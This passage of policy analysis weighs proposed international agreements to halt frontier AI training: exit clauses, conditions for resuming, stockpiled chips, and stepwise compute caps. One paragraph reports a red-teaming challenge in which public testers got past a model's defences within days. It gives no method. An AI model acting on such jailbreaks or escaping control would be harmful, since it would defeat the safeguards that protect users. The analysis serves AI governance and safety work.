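These cases slightly favour a treaty without an end date. A government had to announce and defend its withdrawal to end the INF Treaty, whereas Trump could let New START end by not answering Putin's offer.

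### Terms, renewal and withdrawal

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how START, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and six other agreements or pairs of agreements could end. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly covered parties that wanted to leave early.

Finke recommends limiting training compute for five years while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limit. The parties would have to approve the organisation's conditions, and if they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Governments could therefore start limiting compute before they knew what safe development required. But because the agreement expires by default, a government that wanted to resume training could let it lapse by refusing every proposal.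 MIRI's draft has no end date, so such a government would have to withdraw or persuade the others.

Finke's agreement would let a party leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete, and notes that the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months. MIRI's draft requires twelve months. A shorter notice period helps a party respond to outsiders but gives less protection to the parties that stay. Omitting a withdrawal clause would make leaving harder still, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally bars withdrawal from a treaty that does not provide for it.

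MIRI's draft also requires a departing country to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond earlier treaties. A government leaving because it felt threatened would be very unlikely to give up its most valuable computers, so the clause mainly serves as a warning of the consequences of keeping them.

### Deciding when it is safe to resume

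Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have solved safety problems reliably for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would require "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe, and would gradually permit more kinds of AI as understanding improved.

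Such standards are hard to turn into a test. Finke considers asking an expert council to estimate the risk, but governments might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the experts. A narrower condition might require that testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. In one experiment Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to break a model's defences, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

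A period without AI accidents would be easier to verify, but it would not show that more powerful models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Finke does not recommend any single test, though the final conditions would have to cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. That leaves the hardest decision to people under pressure from companies waiting to restart.

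### What happens to the chips and algorithms

A halt on training does not necessarily stop chip factories. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, there would be about 1,000 times as much at the end of a five-year halt as at the start. Actual growth would probably be slower, since developers would buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, shows that a developer with more compute after a pause would pass later milestones faster than if it had continued at full speed without pausing. This could be a benefit, because the developer would spend less time with each dangerous model, but it would be a danger if risk rises more than proportionally with speed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has warned that chips left unused under an agreement could lead to extremely rapid progress when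 the agreement ends.

Governments cannot take back an algorithm the way they can count or destroy chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year during a five-year halt, developers would need only about 1/240 as much by the end, and they could apply all those improvements to the stockpiled chips at once. MIRI's research limits are meant to prevent this, but they are among the hardest parts of its draft to verify.

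Finke would raise the compute limit in steps. If the parties raised a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP tenfold each year, it would reach 10²⁷ after three years, and they could test models at each level before allowing the next. Inspectors would have to keep working during those years, so the treaty would need to stay in force after the halt ended. If it expired, the limits and the right to inspect would end at the same time.
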